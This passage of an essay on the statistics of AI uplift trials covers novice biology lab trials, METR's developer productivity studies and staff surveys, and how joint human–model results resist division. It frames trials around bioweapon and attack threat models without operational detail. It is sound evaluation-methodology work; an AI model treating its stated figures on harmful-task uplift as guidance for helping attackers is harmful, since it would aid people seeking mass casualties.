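| Success rate among those who reach it | 26/50 = 52% | 32/80 = 40% |
| Success rate among everyone assigned | 26% | 32% |

The model raised the number of successes and made nobody worse at bench work. Yet it appears to lower the success rate by 12 points among those who reached the bench, because 30 clumsy people who would otherwise have dropped out got that far with its help. With other numbers, comparing only the people who reached the bench can make a useless model look helpful.

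A fair comparison would use the people who would have reached the bench in either arm, but we can't identify them. Even if we assume the model never stops anyone from reaching the bench, we know only that 50 of the 80 would have got there without it. Those 50 could account for as few as 2 of the 32 successes or for all of them, so their success rate with the model could be anywhere from 4% to 64%, a range that includes the control arm's 52%.

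Two of the Active Site trial's analyses carry the same risk. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But attendance is measured after assignment, and access to a model could affect it by keeping struggling people interested. The risk looks small here, since the exclusions removed 13 people from one arm and 12 from the other, and two of the people removed from each arm had succeeded. The comparison of all participants should still take precedence.

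Hong and colleagues also found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and they argue that this counts against a simple relation between use and benefit. The finding is weak evidence because nobody randomised how much people used the models. Someone who is stuck may ask more questions than someone who is doing well, which would hide a real benefit. The interval for the odds ratio, 0.71 to 2.73, also includes a large benefit.

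To avoid this problem when studying later steps, researchers can report the share of all participants in each arm who completed each step, as Hong and colleagues did. They can also give every participant a standard starting point for each step, whether or not they finished the previous one. To isolate the effect on bench work, they can randomise participants again before it begins, so that those who planned with the model and those who planned without it are equally likely to have it at the bench.

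### Five people in each arm

In a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a job of about three days. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, one person succeeded without the model and three succeeded with it. If the model had no effect, a split at least that favourable would occur about 26% of the time. With five people per arm, only a gap of four or five successes would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

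The figures after a second attempt are less clear. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives the totals as three of five without the model and four of five with it, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to only two without the model. Before the second attempt, experts also advised participants in both arms who had got stuck. The second attempt therefore compares internet access plus expert advice with and without a model, and the advice may replace some of the help a model would have given.

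The pilot was more useful as a rehearsal. The team first tried a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech, but volunteers found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-only model avoided that problem, though some participants said its long answers slowed them down. Observers can notice such problems with ten people, and fixing them is easier before a large trial starts.

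The Los Alamos team also recommends choosing a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, because a model can't show much uplift on a task that most people manage without it. The Active Site trial used such a task, and the low baseline weakened the trial. Whether a low baseline helps depends on the effect the researchers are looking for. Detecting a 20-point rise takes about 46 people per arm from a baseline of 5% and 94 from a baseline of 40%. Detecting a doubling, as the earlier sample sizes showed, takes far fewer people from a high baseline than from a low one. A very hard task is therefore better for detecting a large jump in the success rate, and a moderately hard one is better for measuring a modest multiplication of it.

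If a task proves too easy, the team suggests adding time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples, so that people without AI struggle to diagnose the problem. This could bias the trial, because researchers who choose obstacles that a model is good at diagnosing will find more uplift than a real project would show. The obstacles should come from the threat being studied. The team's advice to split the task into segments that everyone can attempt is safer, and it gives later steps the standard starting points needed to compare them fairly.

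### Repeating the trial

METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the Active Site trial, draws several lessons from it, including that a trial takes many weeks, while a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. METR therefore proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. The proposal covers only releases that a company can partly reverse by tightening safeguards later, which excludes open-weight models. Because results may arrive after a model is in use, METR also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

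The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench test. Skilled staff were a greater constraint than money, since the project occupied four people for more than a year. METR adds that giving participants another model is easy once they have been recruited. This holds if the model is added to the set everyone can use, but estimating its separate effect requires another group of participants.

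METR doesn't know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what happens outside them. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and 40% of those in the model arm never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Other developers may also build better tools around a model in the months after its release. On the other hand, Active Site supplied equipment and materials that a real novice would have to find. This probably raised the success rates in both arms, but its effect on the difference between them is hard to predict.

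The trial's results led some forecasters to lower their estimates of harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters would put the probability at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with models and 5% without.

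The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the model arm was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat, though they gave these figures before Rodriguez and colleagues had traced many of the failures to wrong advice. If the forecasters are right, another trial of the same size will almost certainly produce another null result, because detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11% takes about 650 people per arm. Detecting a rise of 15 points, which METR gives as an example of a result that would matter for policy, takes only about 80 people per arm.

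A team with 150 participants can therefore repeat the Active Site design to detect large jumps. To measure smaller gains, it should use progress through the steps as its primary outcome and full completion as a secondary one. It also needs a new control arm. METR values the first trial for establishing how well novices do without AI, but five successes among the 76 people in that trial's control arm are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, and a later group of novices may perform differently.

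## Trials with capable operators

A trial with specialists can miss a model's help because many of them finish the task without it, whereas a trial with novices can miss it because they fail so often. Few people qualify for a specialist trial, their time is expensive, and they differ widely even when their qualifications look similar.

Those differences increase the number of people a trial needs. Suppose specialists' completion times have a standard deviation of 10 days. Detecting a saving of 4 days at 80% power would take about 98 people per arm. If the researchers recruit only people with similar training and this halves the standard deviation, they need about 25 per arm, but the result applies only to that narrower group.

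### When most specialists already succeed

If 90% of specialists finish a task alone and 95% finish it with the model, the uplift is 5 percentage points, although the failure rate has halved. Detecting that rise takes about 430 people per arm. No model could add more than 10 points. This *ceiling effect* can keep a small trial from detecting uplift even when everyone using the model succeeds. If 22 of 25 specialists succeed without the model and 25 of 25 succeed with it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 23% of the time.

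When capable operators already succeed at most steps without the model, a small gain at each step can produce a large gain over a whole project. A project that requires ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds 35% of the time. If the model raises the chance at every step to 95%, the project succeeds 60% of the time. The measured uplift would be 5 percentage points in a trial of a single step but 25 in a trial of the whole project.

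When nearly everyone succeeds, time is often a better measure than success rate. Suppose all the specialists finish within a two-week limit, but they take ten working days alone and six with the model. Success rates would show no uplift, yet in 150 working days a team could complete 25 projects instead of 15. The time saved adds to the harm only if time was limiting the team, and not if the team would finish its plan early and then have to wait for materials.

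Because the model can change who finishes, researchers should report the share of each arm that has finished by each day, not the average time of those who finish. For operations that a team can repeat, researchers can count how many the team completes in a fixed period.

A harder task also leaves more room for improvement. The rise from 90% to 95% multiplies the odds of success by about 2.1. If the model multiplied the odds by the same amount on a task that 40% of specialists complete alone, their success rate would rise to about 58%, and a trial would need about 110 people per arm to detect the gain instead of 430. The effect may not be the same, because a model that fixes routine slips might be useless on a problem that most specialists can't solve. The harder task should therefore come from the threat under study.

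### Gains concentrated in a few people

In a hypothetical population of specialists, 1 in 20 lacks a single piece of knowledge that the model can supply. The model raises that person's chance of success by 60 percentage points and doesn't help the other 19, so the average gain is 3 points. Detecting that gain from a baseline of 30% takes about 3,750 people per arm. A treatment arm of 20 specialists has a 36% chance of including nobody who benefits.

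An average gain of 3 points means 30 additional successes in 1,000 similar attempts, whether every specialist gains 3 points or a few gain 60. The average misleads when the people attempting harm differ from the participants. Those stuck at exactly the step where the model helps gain 60 points, and they have more reason than others to use it.

Researchers who suspect such a gap can test for it before the trial and recruit people who have it. If these participants' success rate rises from 30% to 90% with AI, about a dozen people per arm are enough to detect the effect. As with any estimand, the researchers must specify the gap in advance.

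When the gap is unknown, repeated tasks can help identify the people who gain. Suppose the model raises the true success rate of five specialists out of 100 from 30% to 90% and doesn't help the other 95. Each specialist does ten similar tasks with the model and ten without it, and the researchers flag anyone who completes at least six more with it. They would flag about three of the five who gain, and would wrongly flag at least one of the other 95 in only about a quarter of such studies. Each specialist has to do 20 tasks, so the tasks have to be short.

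### Using each specialist as their own comparison

In a *crossover design*, each participant works both with and without the model, on two different tasks of similar difficulty. Lasting differences between people then cancel out. If scores have variance σ² in each condition and a person's two scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between them is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

For the same power, a crossover therefore needs a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the participants of a two-group trial. With a correlation of 0.8, the fraction is 0.2/2, or a tenth. The example below assumes an effect of half a standard deviation and 80% power, for which a two-group trial needs about 126 people in total:

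| Correlation between a person's two scores | Fraction needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 1/10 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 1/20 | 7 |

The smallest trials need a few more people than the formula gives, because the researchers also have to estimate the variance. A crossover halves the number of people needed even if each person's two scores are uncorrelated, because everyone supplies a score in both conditions.

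A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for many kinds of work. It means that stable differences between people account for four fifths of the variation in scores, and luck, mood and the particular task account for the rest. The correlation will be lower if the tasks draw on different skills or if the trial records only success or failure. Researchers can estimate it before they fix the sample size by running a pilot in which people do both tasks without the model.

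In this design, people may do better on the second task because they have warmed up, or worse because they are tired. If everyone works alone first, the measured uplift includes this order effect. Researchers therefore give half of the participants the model on the first task and the other half on the second. If the true uplift is 1 point and practice adds 0.5, the first half shows an uplift of 0.5 and the second half 1.5, which average to the true value of 1.

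Alternating the order doesn't correct for what people learn from the model. Researchers in a drug trial can wait for the first treatment to leave the body, but specialists keep the methods they learned from the model. Suppose working with the model teaches people something worth 0.6 points when they later work alone. Those who had the model first now show an uplift of −0.1 instead of 0.5, and the average falls from 1 to 0.7. A statistical test for this carryover offers little protection, because it compares two groups of people and so loses the precision that justified the crossover.

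Choosing less similar tasks reduces carryover but also lowers the correlation. Another option is a two-group trial in which everyone first does a test task without the model. Adjusting for the test score multiplies the required number of people by 1 − ρ², so at ρ = 0.8 the number falls from 126 to about 46. A crossover needs fewer people, but in the two-group trial nobody in the control arm has learned from the model during the trial. That makes it safer when the harmful task depends on a few facts that people remember once they have seen them.

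### Experienced developers in 2025

The best-documented trials with capable people concern ordinary software work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of two studies by METR. Sixteen developers submitted real tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. For AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

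The design resembles a crossover with many tasks per person. Because the developers described the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task. Other studies of developers have counted lines of code or submissions, which AI can inflate without any gain in useful work. When AI was allowed in this study, developers wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a task to take.

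Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they were wrong about the effect of AI. This is a strong reason not to replace a control condition with participants' opinions.

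The developers' predictions also improved the estimate. The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the tasks assigned to AI were somewhat harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take. Adjusting for those predictions reduced the difference to 19%. Specialists' advance estimates of difficulty are easy to collect, and in small trials they can correct for chance differences in difficulty between the groups.

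Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were overoptimistic about AI and knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it missed context that the developers took for granted. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew better, although the study was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

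An expert attacker may be breaking into an unfamiliar system, without the years of local knowledge that made these developers fast on their own. Becker and colleagues consider their result compatible with large gains in unfamiliar code. *How much does AI impact development speed* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial at Google in which 96 engineers were given the same complex task. AI saved them an estimated 21% or so of their time, though with a wide interval. Both studies involved professionals, so claims about expert uplift need to specify the task and setting as much as claims about novice uplift do.

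*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what similar trials might find if the effect of AI varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Its 95% interval for repeated results runs from 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability that AI slows people down. The interval is wide largely because of the variation assumed from other fields, so it is a guess about how far to generalise, though still a useful warning against treating the 19% result as a constant.

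In a comment on programmer Simon Willison's blog, one of the study's authors raises the problem of heavy AI users losing some of their unaided skill. Suppose a specialist once needed 10 hours for a job, now needs 12 without AI, and needs 9 with it. AI saves 25% of the time compared with working alone today, which indicates what would happen if the specialist lost access. It saves 10% compared with the old way of working, which is what AI has added since its introduction.

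### The repeat and its missing tasks

METR began a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR judged the data too unreliable to show how much AI was helping.

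Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more reluctant.

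The missing tasks could easily cut the measured effect by about half. If AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of 100 equally long tasks and 40% on the other 40, the average saving is 19%. If developers withhold 30 of the tasks with the larger saving, the average for the remaining 70 is 10%.

If developers withhold tasks before random assignment, the comparison is still fair, but it covers only tasks they are willing to do without AI. Abandoning tasks after assignment biases the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI looks too short and AI looks less useful than it is.

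METR therefore regards its estimates as a probable lower bound on the time AI saved. That is reasonable for the withheld tasks, but other errors could bias the estimates in either direction. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. Counting waiting time towards two tasks overstates the time spent with AI, while ignoring it may understate that time. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed between the conditions.

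A trial of harmful tasks could fail in the same way, since security specialists who use AI every day may refuse to work without it. Researchers should ask both those who decline and those who join how much they expect AI to help. If those who decline expect far more help, the trial has probably missed the operators of greatest interest.

### Studies in which nobody gives up AI

METR listed several possible solutions, including shorter sessions with better pay and fixed tasks set by the researchers. It also considered assigning each developer to one condition for the whole study. That stops developers from withholding particular tasks, but it makes them more likely to refuse to join. It also reduces statistical power, because no developer's work is compared across both conditions.

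METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a later pilot in which all participants did the same task with AI. They had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Fixing the task prevents participants from selecting easy or hard ones, and nobody has to work without AI. Measuring running time also leaves more room for improvement than a pass mark.

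This comparison estimates what Fable 5 adds to Opus 4.6, not the total effect of AI. Because it uses a single task, the result may also depend heavily on how strong a model is at that task.

Another proposal replaces the control arm with an estimate of how long an unaided person would take. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests timing engineers as they work with the latest AI on about 50 tasks whose unaided times researchers have already estimated. If each task takes an hour with AI, testing a new model would cost about $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in fields such as cybersecurity. The saving is only useful if the estimates are accurate. If a job takes 4 hours with AI and an estimated 80 hours without it, the estimated speed-up is 20 times. If the unaided time is really 40 hours, the true speed-up is only 10 times, and timing more people with AI won't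 reveal the mistake.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate the time saved in 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff members. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. They cover only tasks for which staff chose to use an AI agent, and people tend to use one where they expect it to help. The method is better at ruling out very large gains than at measuring typical ones.

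The speed-up on AI-assisted tasks can also differ greatly from the gain in the value of people's work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value. Suppose an analyst used to complete ten analyses in a 40-hour week. With AI, the same ten take 32 hours, and the analyst uses the other 8 to make eight data displays that would each have taken 20 hours by hand. The analyst does the old tasks 1.25 times as fast. The new mix of work would have taken 200 hours without AI, an apparent fivefold speed-up. If each display is worth half an analysis, the week's work is worth 1.4 times as much as before.

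For harmful work, the gain in value corresponds most closely to the additional damage. An attacker who uses a model to produce many polished but unnecessary documents may work several times as fast without becoming much more dangerous.

### Developers' claims about their own staff

AI companies have used capable operators from their own research teams to estimate how much their models speed up AI research. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, relied on staff surveys. The surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people. None had a control arm, so the baseline was what employees believed they would have done without the models.

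METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question, and their speed by 3. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged themselves in 2025. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of people approached by email responded, so the sample may also be unrepresentative. METR recommends that companies survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the staff doing the work, and ask about value instead of speed.

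Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate uplift from output instead of opinion. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa used a standard economic formula, in which research output depends on code and on all other work:

uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If coding took half of researchers' time, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. Kwa shows that this figure changes little if coding and other research work are easier or harder to substitute than the formula assumes. The share of time spent coding matters much more, and Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty in setting it at a half. If the share is a third, the uplift is 2, and if it is 30%, the uplift is about 1.9.

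More lines of code may also not mean more useful work. Kwa reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4 using a rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial that AI makes code 1.83 times as long. With this adjustment, the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08 in a version of the model where AI has less effect on important code. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The baseline is the company's past output, so changes in staff, projects or working habits could also affect the result.

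Anthropic's claim in the Mythos Preview card, published in April 2026, sounds much lower. The company says the acceleration is "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress. Part of the gap comes from measuring different things. Speeding up researchers speeds up overall progress by less, because AI research also needs computing power. Under one formula that Kwa cites, an uplift of 2.8 for researchers multiplies the overall pace by only about 1.8, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its claim, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap this explains. Neither estimate is suitable evidence for planners about experts' ability to cause harm.

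### Whether to study experts or novices first

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk* quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as fearing both that AI will give malicious but otherwise average people the means to kill millions and that it will let experts do more damage than before. Researchers with a limited budget still have to decide which group to study first.

The main reason to run trials with experts is that a model may help them long before it can help a novice complete an entire project, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If developers wait for novices to succeed in a trial, they may add safeguards years too late. Some past attackers were also trained. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had made the chemical but failed to work out an effective way to release it. A group like that needs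 help with one stage, and a trial with novices would show little about how much a model would help it.

Evidence from ordinary work gives some reason to doubt that experts always benefit first. Becker and colleagues cite studies in which less experienced workers gained the most, and in their own study AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best. But a beginner in an office can usually do part of the job already. In a long project where every step must succeed, a novice may gain nothing until the model can help with every step, which makes it more plausible that experts benefit first on such projects.

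Novices, however, are far more numerous. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder with a biological weapon, a country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology PhDs would have 300 would-be attackers in the general population and 0.2 among the PhDs. A model that raises the novices' chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points adds 0.3 expected successes, while a 30-point gain for the experts adds 0.06. For the two gains to add equal expected harm, an expert's attack would have to do five times as much damage as a novice's. Skilled people also seem rarely to want to do this. By Transformer's figures, the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

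That calculation depends on a gain too small for any practical trial to detect. If the novices' gain were 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, the experts would account for more of the additional harm. Detecting even a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 novices per arm. So neither a null result in a novice trial of normal size nor the large number of novices can show which group would account for more of the additional harm.

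Expert trials give better early warning if a model is likely to help people past one remaining obstacle, but novice trials are needed to detect when a much larger population becomes capable. A team that can run only one trial should consider people with partial training, such as science graduates who have most of the required skills but lack one. They are easier to recruit than senior specialists and less likely to score so high without the model that the trial can't measure uplift. They also have a better chance than complete beginners of turning a model's help into a finished result.

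## When a joint result cannot be divided between human and model

A science graduate who lacks one skill for a project may rarely finish it alone but often finish it with a model. With enough participants, a trial can measure that gain precisely, but not how much of the finished work came from the graduate and how much from the model. Often no trial could measure this, because the result has no separate parts.

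### Four success rates

The problem shows up once we have the success rates with neither contributor, with each alone and with both. The usual control arm supplies the operator's rate, and the model-only arm supplies the model's. With neither contributor nothing happens, so that rate is zero. Here are two hypothetical tasks:

| | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Operator alone | 10% | 90% |
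| Model alone | 5% | 90% |
| Both | 60% | 92% |
| Loss from removing the model | 50 points | 2 points |
| Loss from removing the operator | 55 points | 2 points |
| Sum of the two losses | 105 points | 4 points |

Uplift is well defined in both columns. The model adds 50 percentage points on the hard task and 2 on the easy one. But the losses from removing the model and from removing the human can't be shares of the joint result. On the hard task they add up to 105 points, although the joint result is only 60. On the easy task they add up to 4, which leaves 88 of the 92 points unassigned.

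The interaction accounts for the mismatch:

interaction = both − operator alone − model alone + neither

The interaction is 60 − 10 − 5 + 0 = 45 points on the hard task and 92 − 90 − 90 + 0 = −88 points on the easy one. When the success rate with neither contributor is zero, the losses from removing each contributor add up to the joint rate plus the interaction (60 + 45 = 105 and 92 − 88 = 4). The losses can therefore serve as shares of the joint rate only if the interaction is zero, as it would be if the operator alone succeeded 20% of the time, the model alone 40% and the two together 60%.

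Suppose there are 100 attempts at each task, and neither contributor spoils an attempt the other would have completed alone. On the hard task, operators could have completed 10 attempts alone and the model 5, perhaps with some overlap, so between 45 and 50 of the 60 successes needed both contributors. Removing either contributor loses all of these, so adding the two losses counts them twice. On the easy task, either contributor could have achieved between 88 and 90 of the 92 successes alone, so removing just one loses none of them.

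A negative interaction therefore doesn't mean that the operator and the model interfered with each other. The word "antagonism" has caused the same confusion in epidemiology. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, discuss a definition under which one factor can block the other's effect, and point out that on one reading the definition also covers two factors competing to cause the same case.

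Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. The interaction is 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6 cases per 100,000 person-years when effects are measured as differences. It disappears when they are measured as ratios, because drinking triples the rate, smoking quadruples it, and doing both multiplies it by 3 × 4 = 12. A claim that an operator and a model "do not interact" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

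### Why interacting causes have no shares

Lewontin (2006, first published 1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that nobody can assign quantities to the causes of a single event if those causes interact. When two men lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot determine who contributed more to the wall by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

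Word counts from session logs don't measure how much each contributor did to make a plan work. An investigator might find that the model wrote 90% of the words, but the operator's 10% could include the one correction without which the plan would have failed.

Lewontin distinguished this problem from finding out which of two alternative causes produced a result. If a fact in a plan came from either a textbook or the model, the question of which one it came from has an answer, and an investigator can look for it.

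One apparent way out is to study many operators and ask how much of the variation in their success comes from skill and how much from access to the model. This is an analysis of variance, and it was Lewontin's main target. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the operator is skilled and also has the model. In the table, skill and access are independent of each other:

| | Mostly skilled operators | Mostly operators with access |
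|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 90% | 50% |
| Have the model | 50% | 90% |
| Success rate | 45% | 45% |
| Variance due to access | 82% | 9% |
| Variance due to skill | 9% | 82% |
| Variance due to interaction | 9% | 9% |

Success has the same causes in both populations, yet the percentages for skill and access are reversed. The percentages are also a poor guide to policy. In the right-hand column, access accounts for only 9% of the variance, but withdrawing the model from everyone would lower the success rate from 45% to zero. Lewontin similarly argued that a trait can be 100% heritable in one population and still change completely when the environment does. The philosopher Northcott later extended this critique and proposed a different measure of causal strength, so we can reject variance shares and still measure causal contributions.

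Rothman and Greenland explain the overlap with the idea of a *sufficient cause*, a minimal set of conditions, called component causes, that together inevitably produce an outcome. For example, a light comes on because of a switch, a power supply, sound wiring and a working bulb. We tend to call the switch the cause because it is usually the last to act, but the light stays off if any of the four is missing.

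An outcome can therefore be fully attributable to each of several components. In the cancer example, people who smoke and drink would have 3 cases instead of 12 if they didn't smoke, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. They would have 4 if they didn't drink, so 67% are attributable to drinking. Rothman and Greenland note that the sum of such fractions has no upper limit.

An unpublished paper from the 1970s proposed that work exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. Their objection holds only if each case has a single cause. Someone who argues that operators' skill explains 80% of successful attacks, so models can explain at most 20%, makes the same error, because every attack that depended on skill might also have needed a model.

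A cause appears stronger when the other causes it needs are more common. Some fowl, for example, develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in just one and calls it genetic. Another farmer who keeps only that strain and varies the feed calls it environmental. Likewise, if people with a particular laboratory skill always succeed at a task when they use a model, and nobody succeeds without both the skill and the model, the same model will show an uplift of 10 percentage points in a trial where 10% of participants have the skill and 60 points where 60% do.

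### When both are necessary, and when either is enough

On the hard task, most successes need both the operator and the model. Evaluators can still answer the main safety question without dividing credit between the two, because the counterfactual baseline shows that withholding the model would lower the success rate from 60% to 10%.

The overlap matters when a government plans several measures against the same harm. Suppose withholding the model would prevent 50 of every 60 successes, and restricting a necessary material would also prevent 50. Together, the two measures can prevent at most 60, not 100. If they mostly prevent the same successes, the second measure adds little as long as the first works, though it is a useful backup if the first fails.

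The easy task is a case of *overdetermination*, in which more causes are present than the outcome needs. The baseline correctly shows that withholding the model would hardly affect these operators, but it doesn't show that the model is harmless. The model-only rate is 90%, so a novice who can do nothing alone might gain about 90 points by submitting the model's work unchanged, while a trial with specialists would report an uplift of 2 points. When a trial finds small uplift and a high model-only rate, the researchers should repeat it with less capable operators.

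### When the model does what the operator would have done

Suppose a specialist could write a working plan in two weeks but has a model write it in an afternoon. Philosophers and lawyers call this *pre-emption*, where one cause produces the outcome before another can. It differs from overdetermination, where each contributor does enough to produce the result, because the specialist never writes their own plan.

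If 90% of specialists finish within the time limit both with and without the model, the uplift in success is zero, even if the model wrote every successful plan in the arm that had access to it. Researchers need session logs to determine who wrote a plan and a control arm to estimate what specialists would have done without the model. These are different questions, so researchers shouldn't use one source to check the other.

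Credit and uplift can differ completely when a joint result cannot be divided. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) study how to share credit when someone could have reached the same result in more than one way. In one of their examples, a creator can choose a route where her own contribution supplies all the value or one where somebody else's does. They prove that any rule meeting certain fairness conditions gives her full credit on the first route and none on the second, even though she could have achieved the same value herself.

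If the other contributor is a model, it gets credit for the whole result under the rule, but its uplift is zero. The rule is based only on how each contributor mattered to the way the creator actually produced the result, whereas uplift depends on what she would have done otherwise. Both figures are valid, but a report shouldn't present one as the other.

### When nobody would have tried the task without the model

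Most uplift trials set a fixed task, which removes one of the ways a model can change harm. People may use a model to attempt something more ambitious than they would otherwise have considered. In the next example, 100 operators choose freely between a lesser task and a greater one that does ten times as much harm:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the lesser task | 100 | 50 |
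| Succeed at it | 40 | 30 |
| Attempt the greater task | 0 | 50 |
| Succeed at it | 0 | 10 |
| Total harm, in lesser-task units | 40 | 130 |

A study that counted only the lesser task would find 10 fewer successes with the model, even though total harm more than tripled. The study couldn't measure the greater task by comparing volunteers, because nobody in the control arm attempts it.

Researchers could assign the larger task to both the group with the model and the group without it. If nobody succeeds without the model and 20% succeed with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. This measures how many people can do the task when told to try, but not how many would choose to try it. The comparison is uninformative for tasks that cannot be attempted without a model. If an operation consists of a model holding thousands of conversations at once, for example, the control group scores zero by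 definition.

The baseline is still useful if the estimand is total harm over a period instead of success at one task. The researchers must then decide how much worse the greater task is. The uplift is 90 units if the greater task does ten times the harm (30 + 100 − 40), but only 10 if it does twice the harm (30 + 20 − 40). This weight is a value judgement, and the planners should fix it before the trial.

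To measure how AI affects people's choice of task, experiments also have to assign access before participants choose. In METR's 2025 trial, participants listed their tasks before access was assigned, which suits measuring speed on a fixed list but excludes any effect on the choice of task. A safer study of harmful work could tell participants which tools they will have, then let them choose among proxy tasks of varying ambition. Its weakness is that paid volunteers may choose very differently from people who want to do harm.

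### When the operator's skill came from earlier models

Suppose operators succeeded 10% of the time before they had any AI. After two years of learning from models, they succeed 35% of the time unaided and 50% of the time with a new model. A trial run today with an unaided control arm would measure an uplift of 15 points, but the operators' success rate with the new model is 40 points higher than it was before they had any AI.

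The 15 points correctly estimate what withholding the new model would prevent. The other 35 points are not independent of AI, but earlier models can't be credited with all 25 points of unaided improvement, because the operators also gained other experience in those two years. Separating the effect of earlier models from the effect of that experience would take a trial that randomly kept some people away from AI for years, and few capable operators would agree to that.

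A developer also cannot reverse the 25-point gain by withdrawing models. Even without any models, these operators would still succeed 35% of the time, at least until their skills faded. Small uplift from the latest release may be partly due to how much people learned from earlier releases.

Contributors can interact without acting at the same time. Rothman and Greenland describe a person whose old head injury affects their balance and who, many years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are both component causes of the broken hip. Likewise, skill that an operator learned from a model in 2024 can combine with a new model in 2026. Learning that skill took both the earlier model and the operator's effort, so the "human part" of the new result already contains a joint result that is just as hard to divide.

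### Dividing the result with the Shapley value

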